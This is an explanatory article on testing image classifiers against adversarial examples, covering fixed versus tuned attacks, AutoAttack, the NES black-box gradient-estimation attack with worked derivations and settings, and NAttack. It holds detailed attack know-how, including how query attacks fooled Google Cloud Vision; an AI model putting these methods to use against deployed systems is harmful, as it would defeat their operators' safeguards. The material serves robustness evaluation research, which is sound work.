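# Adversarial attacks that tune their own settings, and what they show about robustness tests with a fixed attack

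## What does a robustness test with a fixed attack measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to fool it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a list of classes. An attacker can often make a classifier answer wrongly by changing a picture so little that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to early work on spam filters, before attacks on neural networks. It dates the first effective methods for building adversarial examples against neural networks to 2013.

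To measure a model's robustness, testers run an attack algorithm on each image in a test set. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy under that attack. The algorithm has settings, or hyperparameters, such as how much it changes the image at each step and how many steps it takes. In a fixed-attack evaluation, the tester chooses the attack and its settings before seeing the model and does not change them for it. In a tuned attack, the tester searches for settings that work well against the particular model being tested.

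A low score means that the attack worked, but a high score could come from a robust model or from poorly chosen attack settings, and the score alone does not show which.

### The attacker's problem

Every test assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to make the model predict any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). The main limit on capability is the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the largest change to the input that the threat model allows, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so a colour value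 on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8.

Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind match real threats poorly. They defend these budgets as well-defined, and think a model that fails under a small norm-bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too.

Attacks fall into two broad families, depending on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's error fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and each input submitted counts as one query. The output may include a score for every class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes harder cases, in which the attacker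 has a limited number of queries, sees scores for only the top few classes, or sees labels without scores.

Given an image x with correct class c, the attacker looks for a nearby image z that the model gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_{z}\; L(g(z), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\| \le \epsilon, \quad z \in [0,1]^d$$

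Here g(z) is the model's class scores on z, and d is the number of pixel values, each scaled to between 0 and 1. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the model to choose a wrong class, but that outcome is yes-or-no and has no gradient to follow, so the attack increases L as a stand-in, which may change the class along the way. The choice of L is therefore one of the attack's settings.

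The standard white-box method for this problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at x or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves the image by a set distance, called the step size, in the direction that raises the loss. If the image is then outside the allowed region, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this process for a chosen number of steps. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by exactly the step size, and the projection clips each value to its allowed range. A tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the number of restarts and the loss. Black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from queries add further choices. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude.

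### Why the score is an upper bound

Testers want to know a model's robust accuracy, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget makes the model wrong. This definition does not depend on any attack, but nobody can check it directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 8 whole steps either way, there are about 17 to the power 3,072 candidate images to check around just one original.

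So the tester runs an attack instead. A successful attack produces an image within the budget that the model gets wrong, but a failed one shows only that this search, with these settings, found no such image. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of testing to looking for bugs in software.

Write R* for the true robust accuracy on a set of test images and R(h) for the robust accuracy under an attack with settings h. The images that survive the attack are of two sorts: those with no adversarial example in reach, and those that have one which the attack missed. If M(h) is the share of missed images, then

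$$R(h) = R^* + M(h), \qquad M(h) \ge 0$$

A fixed-attack evaluation measures this sum. Since M(h) is never negative, R(h) is an upper bound on R* whatever the settings. And because the bound holds for every setting, it holds for the best one:

$$R^* \;\le\; \min_{h} R(h) \;\le\; R(h_0)$$

where h₀ is the default. Searching over settings can lower the bound or leave it where it was. (The second inequality assumes that the default is among the settings tried. A search that leaves it out can end up with a weaker attack than it started with.)

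In papers that count errors rather than survivors, the same fact appears as a lower bound. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's true risk by its loss on the worst allowed input. It calls the difference between the true risk and the risk measured with one particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Obscurity can account for most of the score. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 models, kept 75% accuracy in the paper's replication of the defence's original evaluation but less than 10% under an attack that did not rely on gradients, so at least 65 points of the first figure were due to M.

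Gradient obfuscation produces gaps of this kind. A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples, so M rises while R* stays the same.

The upper bound is sometimes nearly exact. A few models come with a mathematical proof that a certain share of test images has no adversarial example within the budget, which gives a lower bound on R*. One such model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein's attack measured 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so tuning could lower the score by at most 0.64 points. But such proofs usually require a network designed to permit them, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and for most models the tester has only the upper bound.

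This matters when people compare models. If one model scores 60% and another 50% under the same fixed attack, the first may still be less robust, because the attack may suit the second model and miss a great deal on the first. Using identical settings does not equalise M. Mura and colleagues note that the best settings may differ between models, so they repeat their search for each new model. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on attacks that paraphrase text, draws on the same asymmetry when it asks researchers to publish failed attacks together with the search procedure behind them, and not as evidence of robustness.

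Testers can legitimately tune an attack on the test images, even though tuning a classifier on its own test set inflates its score. Each altered image that the model misclassifies is a genuine counterexample, however the tester found it. The exception is a model with random components, which may classify the same image differently when the tester submits it again.

### The best single setting and the worst case per image

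"Minimising over settings" can mean two things. Suppose that, out of five images, setting A breaks images 1 and 2, setting B breaks images 2, 3 and 4, and neither breaks image 5.

| Image | Setting A | Setting B | Whichever works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | survives | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken |
| 3 | survives | broken | broken |
| 4 | survives | broken | broken |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives |
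| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% | 20% |

A tester who must use one setting for the whole model picks B and reports 40% robust accuracy. Choosing the setting separately for each image lowers the figure to 20%, because A succeeds on image 1 and B succeeds on images 3 and 4. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the per-image figure is never higher than the single-setting one. The true robust accuracy here is either 20% or zero, depending on whether any allowed attack can succeed on image 5.

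Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named the per-image method attack bundling and showed how far the two figures can diverge. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 images, the best single attack leaves robust accuracy at 99%, while all the attacks bundled together leave it at 0%. The two figures are usually much closer in practice. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's experiments, robust accuracy was 59.54% under the best of four attacks and 59.53% under the four combined. On another model, the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%.

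The right figure depends on the attacker one has in mind. Bundling assumes an attacker who can try several attacks on an image and see which worked, as anyone with a private copy of the model can. Goodfellow notes that an attacker with little time may have to commit to one attack, and that a service might ban a user who seems to be experimenting. The per-image figure is the right one for worst-case robustness, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it.

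A fair comparison between tuned and fixed attacks gives both the same number of attempts. Goodfellow observes that restarting one attack from several random points is already a form of bundling. If a tester compares the per-image worst case over fifty settings with a single run of the default, part of any drop in accuracy comes from having fifty attempts. Only the drop that remains after the default also gets fifty restarts can be attributed to better settings.

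### What AutoAttack contains, and what it holds fixed

The best-known fixed attack is AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein released in 2020. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and cross-entropy is the loss on which most classifiers train. This attack is untargeted and runs for 100 steps from a single start.
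- APGD with a targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest on the original image. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. Cross-entropy lacks that property, and on a model with very large scores its gradient can round to zero.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also aimed at nine classes. It looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, where PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget.
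- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and reads the model's scores, with 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, so its score is a worst case per image over four attacks.

Parts of AutoAttack adapt as it runs. APGD, for instance, shortens its step when progress stalls. But Croce and Hein kept the rule for shortening the step, the losses, the number of steps (100) and the number of queries (5,000) the same across datasets, models and norms. "Parameter-free" in their title means that the user has no settings to choose. They still needed a modified version for models with random components. It drops FAB, averages 20 gradient computations at each step and cuts Square Attack to 1,000 iterations.

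Much of the appeal of a fixed attack is that its settings stay the same for every model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to score a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, which would be hard to run if every entry needed an expert. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still lists fixed hyperparameters among the reasons for AutoAttack's popularity.

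Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, treat the same property as an inherent limit, since whoever fixes an attack in advance does so without knowing the defence. Before AutoAttack existed, Carlini and colleagues had objected that researchers adapt default attack settings to existing defences, and that those settings have a good chance of doing badly on a new one. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences, and the RobustBench team invites outside evaluations with attacks built for a particular defence, especially where there are signs that AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

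### Changing the attack without changing the rules

A tuned attack works under the same threat model as the fixed attack it replaces. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. To refute that claim, an attacker must find adversarial examples within that distance. Examples found under a different norm may be useful to know about, but they don't refute the claim.

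The budget ε is therefore not an attack setting, even if it appears in the same line of code as the step size. Raising ε also lowers the score, but it makes the attacker's task easier, so R* itself falls. Tuning shrinks M without changing R*. Yao and colleagues formally define the search as one over attacks, with the distance limit held constant.

The amount of computation can be a setting of the attack or part of the threat model. For white-box attacks, Carlini and colleagues treat the number of steps as a setting, arguing that few reasonable threat models describe an attacker who can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. For black-box attacks, the number of queries often belongs to the threat model, because a service may charge for them or cap them. An attacker with a limit of 10,000 queries can take 200 steps with 50 queries per gradient estimate, or 100 steps with 100 queries per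 estimate. Choosing between these is tuning, but raising the limit to 20,000 changes the threat model. It is harder to say whether the trial runs used to find good settings should count toward the limit. A tester who owns the model can make as many as computing time allows, whereas an outside attacker may have to use some of the 10,000 queries for them. A report of a tuned black-box score therefore needs to state whether the limit includes the trial runs.

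## How does a natural evolution strategies attack work, and which settings must be chosen?

PGD needs the gradient of the loss, which a black-box attacker cannot compute. The attacker can still submit slightly altered copies of an image and see how the model's scores change. An attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES) uses those changes to estimate the gradient and runs PGD with the estimate. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this attack, and the same four researchers extended it in their 2018 paper on limited queries and information. They adapted it from a general method for optimising functions that one can evaluate but not differentiate, which Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) set out in *Natural Evolution Strategies*.

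This method of estimating the gradient is still used. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used in attacks that read a model's scores. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) uses it in an attack meant to slow down vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

### From scores to a gradient

Let F(z) be the loss L(g(z), c) as a function of the image z alone. One query gives the attacker the scores g(z), from which they can compute F(z).

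The derivation begins by replacing the loss at z with its average over a cloud of random points around z. The cloud is a Gaussian centred on z, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. This σ is the sampling width. If π(w | z) is the density of the Gaussian at a point w, the average is

$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(z,\,\sigma^2 I)}[F(w)] = \int F(w)\,\pi(w \mid z)\,dw$$

J is a blurred version of F that is smooth even where F has kinks or jumps. When σ is small, J and F have nearly the same gradient wherever F is smooth.

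Now differentiate J with respect to z. On the right-hand side, z appears only in the density, so the derivative falls on π, and nobody has to differentiate F. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

$$\nabla_z J(z) = \int F(w)\,\frac{\nabla_z \pi(w \mid z)}{\pi(w \mid z)}\,\pi(w \mid z)\,dw = \mathbb{E}\big[F(w)\,\nabla_z \log \pi(w \mid z)\big]$$

because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. Wierstra and colleagues call this identity the "log-likelihood trick". It turns a gradient into an average, and an attacker can estimate an average by sampling.

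For a Gaussian, log π(w | z) is −‖w − z‖²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to z is (w − z)/σ². If the attacker writes each probe as w = z + σu, where u is a vector of standard normal random numbers, this gradient is just u/σ. The attacker draws n such vectors, queries the model at each probe, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(z + \sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

The attack weights each random direction by the loss measured after a step in that direction, so the weighted average tends to point toward higher loss.

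### Sampling in pairs

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. For example, if the loss is about 2 everywhere near z and σ is 0.001, the formula multiplies every random direction by about 2,000, whatever the slope of the loss in that direction. These large terms cancel when averaged over enough probes, but 50 probes are too few.

The remedy is to sample in mirrored pairs, which statisticians call antithetic sampling. For every probe z + σu, the attacker also queries z − σu. With m pairs, and so n = 2m queries, the same formula becomes

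$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{F(z + \sigma u_i) - F(z - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Subtracting one probe's loss from the other's cancels the terms they share, including the constant part of the loss and its curvature. This leaves the slope of the loss along u, apart from an error that shrinks with σ². The estimate is therefore an average of random directions, each multiplied by the slope measured along it.

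Javeri and colleagues give a one-sided version, which compares each probe with the unaltered image by computing (F(z + σu) − F(z))/σ. It needs m + 1 queries for m directions, whereas pairs need 2m, so the attacker can try almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries. But the curvature no longer cancels, which adds noise to the estimate.

### One update by hand

Take an "image" with two pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.4), and let the loss be F(z) = z₁² − z₂². At x the loss is 0.20 and the true gradient is (1.2, −0.8), but the attacker does not know this. The attacker chooses a sampling width of 0.1 and draws two random directions, (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). This takes four queries:

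| Direction u | F(x + σu) | F(x − σu) | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2875 | 0.1275 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.4) |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.36 | −1.8 | (0.9, −2.7) |

Each slope is the difference between the two losses divided by 2σ = 0.2. The average of the last column is the gradient estimate, (0.85, −1.15). It is about 20 degrees off the true direction, but both signs are right.

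PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the signs of the estimated gradient. With a step size of 0.03, it raises the first value and lowers the second by that amount, which gives (0.63, 0.37) and increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.26. If the next estimate has the same signs, the second step leads to (0.66, 0.34). With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the projection then moves the point back to (0.65, 0.35), where the loss is 0.30, the highest within the budget.

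If the attacker had stopped after the first pair, the estimate would have been (0.8, 0.4). The second component would have had the wrong sign, so the attack would have moved that pixel value in the wrong direction.

### Fifty probes for 268,203 pixel values

Inception v3, the classifier that the 2018 paper attacked, takes images with 268,203 pixel values. Measuring the slope along each one separately would take 268,204 queries for one gradient, but the NES attack estimates the gradient with about 50.

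An estimate from so few probes is poor, as measured by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With m pairs and d pixel values, where d is much larger than m, it is roughly the square root of m/d. For 25 pairs on Inception v3, it is about 0.01, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

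In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) help explain why the attack works anyway. They gave a one-step attack a gradient in which a random 20% of the signs were correct and the rest were random. At a budget of 0.05, the classifier then got more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images wrong. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, which Inception v3 sorts into 1,000 classes.) Those signs were still much more accurate than those from a 25-pair estimate, but an attack takes many steps. They also found that the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Since the gradient changes slowly and the errors are random, the errors partly cancel over many steps, while the small correct part of each estimate adds up.

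The three researchers also proved that, when there are far fewer probes than pixel values, the NES estimate nearly matches a least-squares estimate from the same number of queries. Least squares gives the best possible estimate from random probes without advance knowledge of the gradient. An attacker who wants more from the same queries therefore needs outside knowledge or better settings for the parts of the attack around the estimator.

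### The attack loop and its settings

The complete attack on a classifier that returns all its scores runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, z₀ = x.
2. Draw n/2 random directions and query the n images z_t ± σu_i.
3. Combine the n losses into the paired gradient estimate g_t.
4. Average the estimate with earlier ones. A common form of this averaging, called momentum, is v_t = βv_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t.
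5. Take a sign step and project the result back into the allowed region:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\big)$$

6. Stop if the model now gives the answer the attacker wants, or if the queries have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Here Π is the same projection as in PGD. An attack with T steps and n samples per step uses T × n queries, plus one per step if the attacker checks the new image separately.

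The attacker has to choose everything in this table before the first query:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling width σ | How far the probes lie from the current image | 0.001 |
| Samples per step n | How many probes go into each gradient estimate | 50 |
| Step size η | How far each pixel value moves at each step | 0.01 |
| Momentum β | How much earlier estimates count | In use, but absent from the paper's list of settings |
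| Number of steps T | How long the attack runs | As many as a cap of 1 million queries allows |
| Loss F | What the attack tries to raise | The model's probability for the target class |

Ilyas and colleagues include the perturbation budget ε = 0.05 in the same list, although it belongs to the threat model. Their value of 50 for n is ambiguous. In the text, n is the total number of probes, but in the pseudocode the attack draws n directions and queries both sides of each, which would make 100 queries per step. Anyone who repeats the attack from the paper alone could get the query count wrong by a factor of two.

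The settings interact. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.05, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the allowed region in five steps, so most steps in a long run revise signs that earlier steps got wrong. Momentum helps because it combines the probes from several steps. Choosing the sampling width involves a trade-off, which *Prior Convictions* describes for finite differences in general. A smaller width measures the slope more accurately, until rounding and noise in the scores obscure the difference between the two probes.

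The choice of loss depends partly on what the model returns. Javeri and colleagues use the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which an untargeted attacker tries to shrink. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service for labelling images, returned a list of labels of varying length with "confidence scores" that did not seem to be probabilities. To stop it from recognising a rifle, the 2017 paper based its loss on the highest score of any label close in meaning to "gun". The attack lowered that score until the original label disappeared.

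### What the attack leaves out of natural evolution strategies

The algorithm of Wierstra and colleagues optimises the Gaussian search distribution itself, rather than using it only to measure slopes. The distribution has a centre μ and a covariance matrix, which sets its width in every direction. At each step the algorithm samples points from the distribution, evaluates the function at those points, and updates the centre and covariance matrix to raise the function's expected value. The distribution can start wide to explore, then narrow as the centre approaches an optimum.

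The obvious way to do this is to apply the log-likelihood identity to the width as well as to the centre, and then follow the ordinary gradient. Wierstra and colleagues show that this fails even in one dimension. There the derivatives of log π are

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \mu} = \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{(w - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^3}$$

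A typical sample lies about σ away from the centre, so both derivatives are of the order of 1/σ. σ has to shrink for the search to locate an optimum precisely, but the updates grow as it shrinks. Eventually one of them moves the centre far past the optimum, and the search starts again. The ordinary gradient fails in this way even on the function z², whose minimum is at zero. If σ starts very large, the updates are instead tiny.

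Their solution is the natural gradient, which gives the method its name. It measures the length of an update by how much the distribution changes, whereas the ordinary gradient uses how much the parameters change. The measure of change in the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇log π times its own transpose.

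The version for problems with many dimensions, separable NES, keeps one width per coordinate and ignores correlations between coordinates. For each coordinate it makes the updates

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu\,\sigma \sum_k a_k u_k, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\Big(\frac{\eta_\sigma}{2} \sum_k a_k (u_k^2 - 1)\Big)$$

where a_k is a weight that depends only on the rank of sample k, positive for the best samples and negative for the worst. The quantity u_k² − 1 is positive when the sample landed more than one standard deviation from the centre. So if the best samples are the distant ones, the width grows, and if they are the close ones, it shrinks.

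Learning the full shape is infeasible for images because the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 36 billion for an Inception v3 image. But the separable version only doubles the number of quantities to learn, so size alone does not explain why the attack keeps its width fixed.

Ilyas and colleagues took their variant, including its fixed width σ, from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Salimans and colleagues held σ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting it during training. The 2017 and 2018 attack papers do not test whether this finding about network weights also holds for the pixels of an image under attack.

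When the width σ is fixed, the natural gradient differs from the ordinary gradient only in step size. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, show that the Fisher matrix is then the identity matrix divided by σ², so the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by σ². They note that Ilyas and colleagues did not use the natural gradient. With a sign step, it would have made no difference, since multiplying by a positive number changes no signs. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, point out that papers on adversarial attacks use the name NES for the plain search gradient, which Wierstra and colleagues presented as a starting point and then improved on.

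The simplification leaves the attacker with three jobs that the original algorithm did for itself.

The attacker has to find a good width. If the width is wrong for a particular model, nothing in the run corrects it.

The attacker also has to match the step size to the width, σ. In separable NES, the update of the centre contains σ as a factor, so the steps get smaller as the samples get closer to the centre. In the attack, the step size and σ are independent settings. At the 2018 values, each step changes a pixel value ten times as much as a typical probe does.

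And the attacker has to choose the scale of the loss with some care. Because separable NES uses ranks, any change to the loss that preserves the order of the samples leaves the update as it was. The attack uses the raw values, so it can matter whether the loss is a probability or its logarithm. (The 2017 version of the attack used the logarithm and the 2018 pseudocode uses the probability. At a width as small as 0.001 the two point in nearly the same direction, but at larger widths they can differ.)

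### What the original attack achieved

The first experiments tested targeted attacks at a budget of 0.05. They used 1,000 random test images from each dataset, a random target class for each image, and a cap of 1 million queries. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the 2017 attack succeeded for 99.6% of the images with a mean of 4,910 queries. On Inception v3, it succeeded for 99.2% with a mean of 24,780. According to the paper, this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods based on gradient estimates needed.

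The 2018 paper again reports a 99.2% success rate for Inception v3, but gives the median number of queries, 11,550, instead of the mean. The median is less than half the earlier mean, probably because a minority of hard images took far more queries than the rest. At 50 queries per step, 11,550 queries is 231 steps.

Ilyas and colleagues adapted the attack to a partial-information setting, where only the scores of the top few classes are visible. The target class is normally not among them, so the attack has no score to raise. It therefore starts from a picture that already belongs to the target class, such as a dog, and works towards the original image. It alternates between shrinking the allowed distance from the original, as far as it can while keeping "dog" among the visible classes, and taking NES steps that raise the score for "dog". With only the top class and its score visible, the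 attack succeeded for 93.6% of images at a median of 49,624 queries. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* reported an earlier run with the top ten classes visible, which succeeded for 95.5% at a mean of 104,342 queries. The same method made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog, with an allowed distance of 0.1.

In the label-only setting, where no score is available, the attacker adds small random changes to the image many times and averages the target class's rank. If the target class keeps its rank under these changes, the image is probably well inside that class. The attacker then runs the partial-information attack with this average in place of the score. Each value of the loss now takes 50 queries instead of one, so a gradient estimate with 50 probes takes 2,500. The attack succeeded for 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

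The partial-information variant adds settings for the starting distance (0.5 in the paper), the rate at which to reduce it (0.001), and the upper and lower limits on the step size. The label-only variant also adds settings for the number of random changes (50) and their size (0.001).

The high success rates were against an undefended Inception v3, with a generous query limit. The attack used one group of settings for every image, and little tuning was needed because nearly every attack eventually succeeded. *Prior Convictions* set a tighter limit of 10,000 queries per image and found the NES settings by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list of candidate values. Its attacks were untargeted, which is easier, but NES still failed on 22.2% of images under the ℓ∞ norm and on 34.4% under ℓ2.

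The paper's own attack failed on only 4.6% and 15.5%. It uses two facts about gradients that are known in advance. Gradients at successive steps are similar, so the attack carries its estimate from each step to the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so it treats small square tiles of the image as single units. Its settings also came from a grid search. Untuned default settings therefore do not explain the gap, and no choice of σ, n and η seems likely to have closed it.

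NES compares better with some newer methods. Roith and colleagues tested it against consensus-based optimisation, which moves a population of candidate images towards a weighted average of its members. The newer method did better than NES on easier tasks, such as targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but it did worse than NES and every other method they tried on targeted ImageNet attacks.

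### NAttack: learning a distribution of adversarial examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2019) partly returned to the original algorithm in *NATTACK*. Their attack looks for a probability distribution over the allowed region whose samples are likely to fool the model. It uses NES to find the centre of the distribution. Li and colleagues describe the width as something to be learned too, but they choose it by grid search and then hold it fixed.

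Each step of NAttack goes as follows. The attack draws 300 samples from a Gaussian with centre μ and width σ. It passes each one through the function ½(tanh(·) + 1), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image. It projects that image into the allowed region around the original and only then queries the model. The loss is the gap between the log-probability of the correct class and that of the strongest wrong class, cut off at zero once the model errs. The attack then standardises the 300 losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and updates

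$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \frac{\eta}{300\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{300} \hat f_i\,u_i$$

where f̂_i is the standardised loss of sample i. The minus sign is there because this loss falls as the attack succeeds. Subtracting the mean does much the same job as sampling in pairs, since it removes the part of the loss that all samples share. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a steady size, and Li and colleagues found that the attack then converges well with a constant step size.

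NAttack was tested on 13 defences and two undefended networks. It succeeded on every image against six of the defences and on more than 90% of images against another five. Against pixel deflection, a defence that alters the image before classifying it, NAttack succeeded on 100% of images and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues on 8.5%. The difference was much smaller on a standard adversarially trained model, which had learned from adversarial examples. There, NAttack succeeded on 47.9% of images and the other attack on 40.3%.

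Li and colleagues ran an ablation in which they added the parts of NAttack to the older attack one at a time. On a defence that combines adversarial training with a special encoding of pixel values, the older attack succeeded on 42.3% of images. Projecting each sample before the query instead of after the update raised this to 54.7%. Adding the tanh transformation raised it to 83.3%, and then standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%, almost level with NAttack's 91.2%. These are changes to the algorithm itself and do not appear in the table of settings above, so a search over σ, n and η alone would not have found them. Li and colleagues also suggest that some defended networks are not smooth, which makes NES gradient estimates unreliable. This is less informative than the ablation and cannot be the whole explanation, because both attacks follow the gradient of a blurred loss.

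NAttack still has the usual settings, but their values differ greatly from those of the 2018 attack. Li and colleagues used a width of 0.1, 300 samples per step, a step size of 0.008 and at most 600 steps, which allows up to 180,000 queries per image. The width applies before the tanh transformation, so it moves a mid-grey pixel value by about 0.05 and a very dark or bright one by less. These shifts are still up to 50 times as large as those in the 2018 attack. The starting point also affects the attack's speed. When Li and colleagues trained a separate network to predict a good initial μ, the time to break an ImageNet image fell from about 71 seconds to 48.

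With these values, NAttack defeated most of the defences. For the images on which it still failed, the researchers adjusted the step size and the number of samples and attacked again. They had also tuned the sample count and width of the older attack, but they describe this second pass only for NAttack. NAttack's published success rates therefore count an image as a success if any of the settings tried on it worked, and some of the defences would have looked more robust against the first group of settings alone.

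## How much do the sampling width, sample count and step size matter?

The sampling widths listed for published attacks that estimate gradients from queries range from 0.000001 to 1, and the sample counts range from 3 to 300 per step. If an attack succeeds about equally often across these ranges, fixing its settings weakens a robustness test only a little. But if success falls quickly away from the best value, and that value differs between models, a test with fixed settings can make a weak model look robust.

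### Width on a rippled loss

The single-input loss f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) has an average slope of 1, with ripples about 0.06 apart. An attacker who wants to raise the loss over more than one ripple should increase x. The slope at any one point is a poor guide to which way to move, because it is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −9 to 11.

NES estimates the slope of the loss after averaging over a Gaussian of width σ. Averaging a sine wave in this way makes it lower without changing its frequency, so the smoothed gradient is

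$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = 1 + 10\cos(100x)\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$$

| Width σ | Largest contribution of the ripple to the slope | Share of points where the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 6.07 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 1.35 | 24% |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0% |

At a width of 0.001, the attack follows every ripple, and the smoothed gradient has the wrong sign almost half the time. At 0.05, the gradient is almost exactly 1 everywhere. More samples would not correct the sign errors at the narrow width, because the values in the table are already based on a perfect estimate of the smoothed gradient.

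A wide distribution also blurs detail that the attacker needs. Sampling with width σ multiplies the height of a wave of frequency k by exp(−(kσ)²/2), whether the wave is a nuisance or forms the slope of a hill with an adversarial example at the top. If that hill is ten times as broad as the ripples above, a width of 0.05 keeps 88% of its slope, but a width of 0.5 removes nearly all of it.

The theory of these estimators treats smoothing as a source of bias. For Gaussian probes, a bound in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) becomes

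$$|f_\sigma(x) - f(x)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 L d$$

where d is the number of inputs and L limits how fast the slope can change. Doubling the width quadruples the bound. But closeness to the original loss is not quite what an attacker wants. In the example, the smoothed loss at a width of 0.001 stays within 0.0005 of f and misleads the attack at 47% of points. At 0.05 it differs from f by up to 0.1, the full height of the ripple, and gives the right direction everywhere.

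The guarantee that Ilyas and colleagues give for their estimator has a similar limitation. It applies as the sampling width σ goes to zero, and it compares the length of the estimate with that of the true gradient. A sign step ignores length, and on a rippled loss the true gradient itself often has the wrong sign.

An attacker also cannot calculate the right width in advance. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which applies an estimator of this kind to a text generator, points out that queries alone cannot confirm the smoothness conditions that such bounds require. The attacker has to try several widths and see which works.

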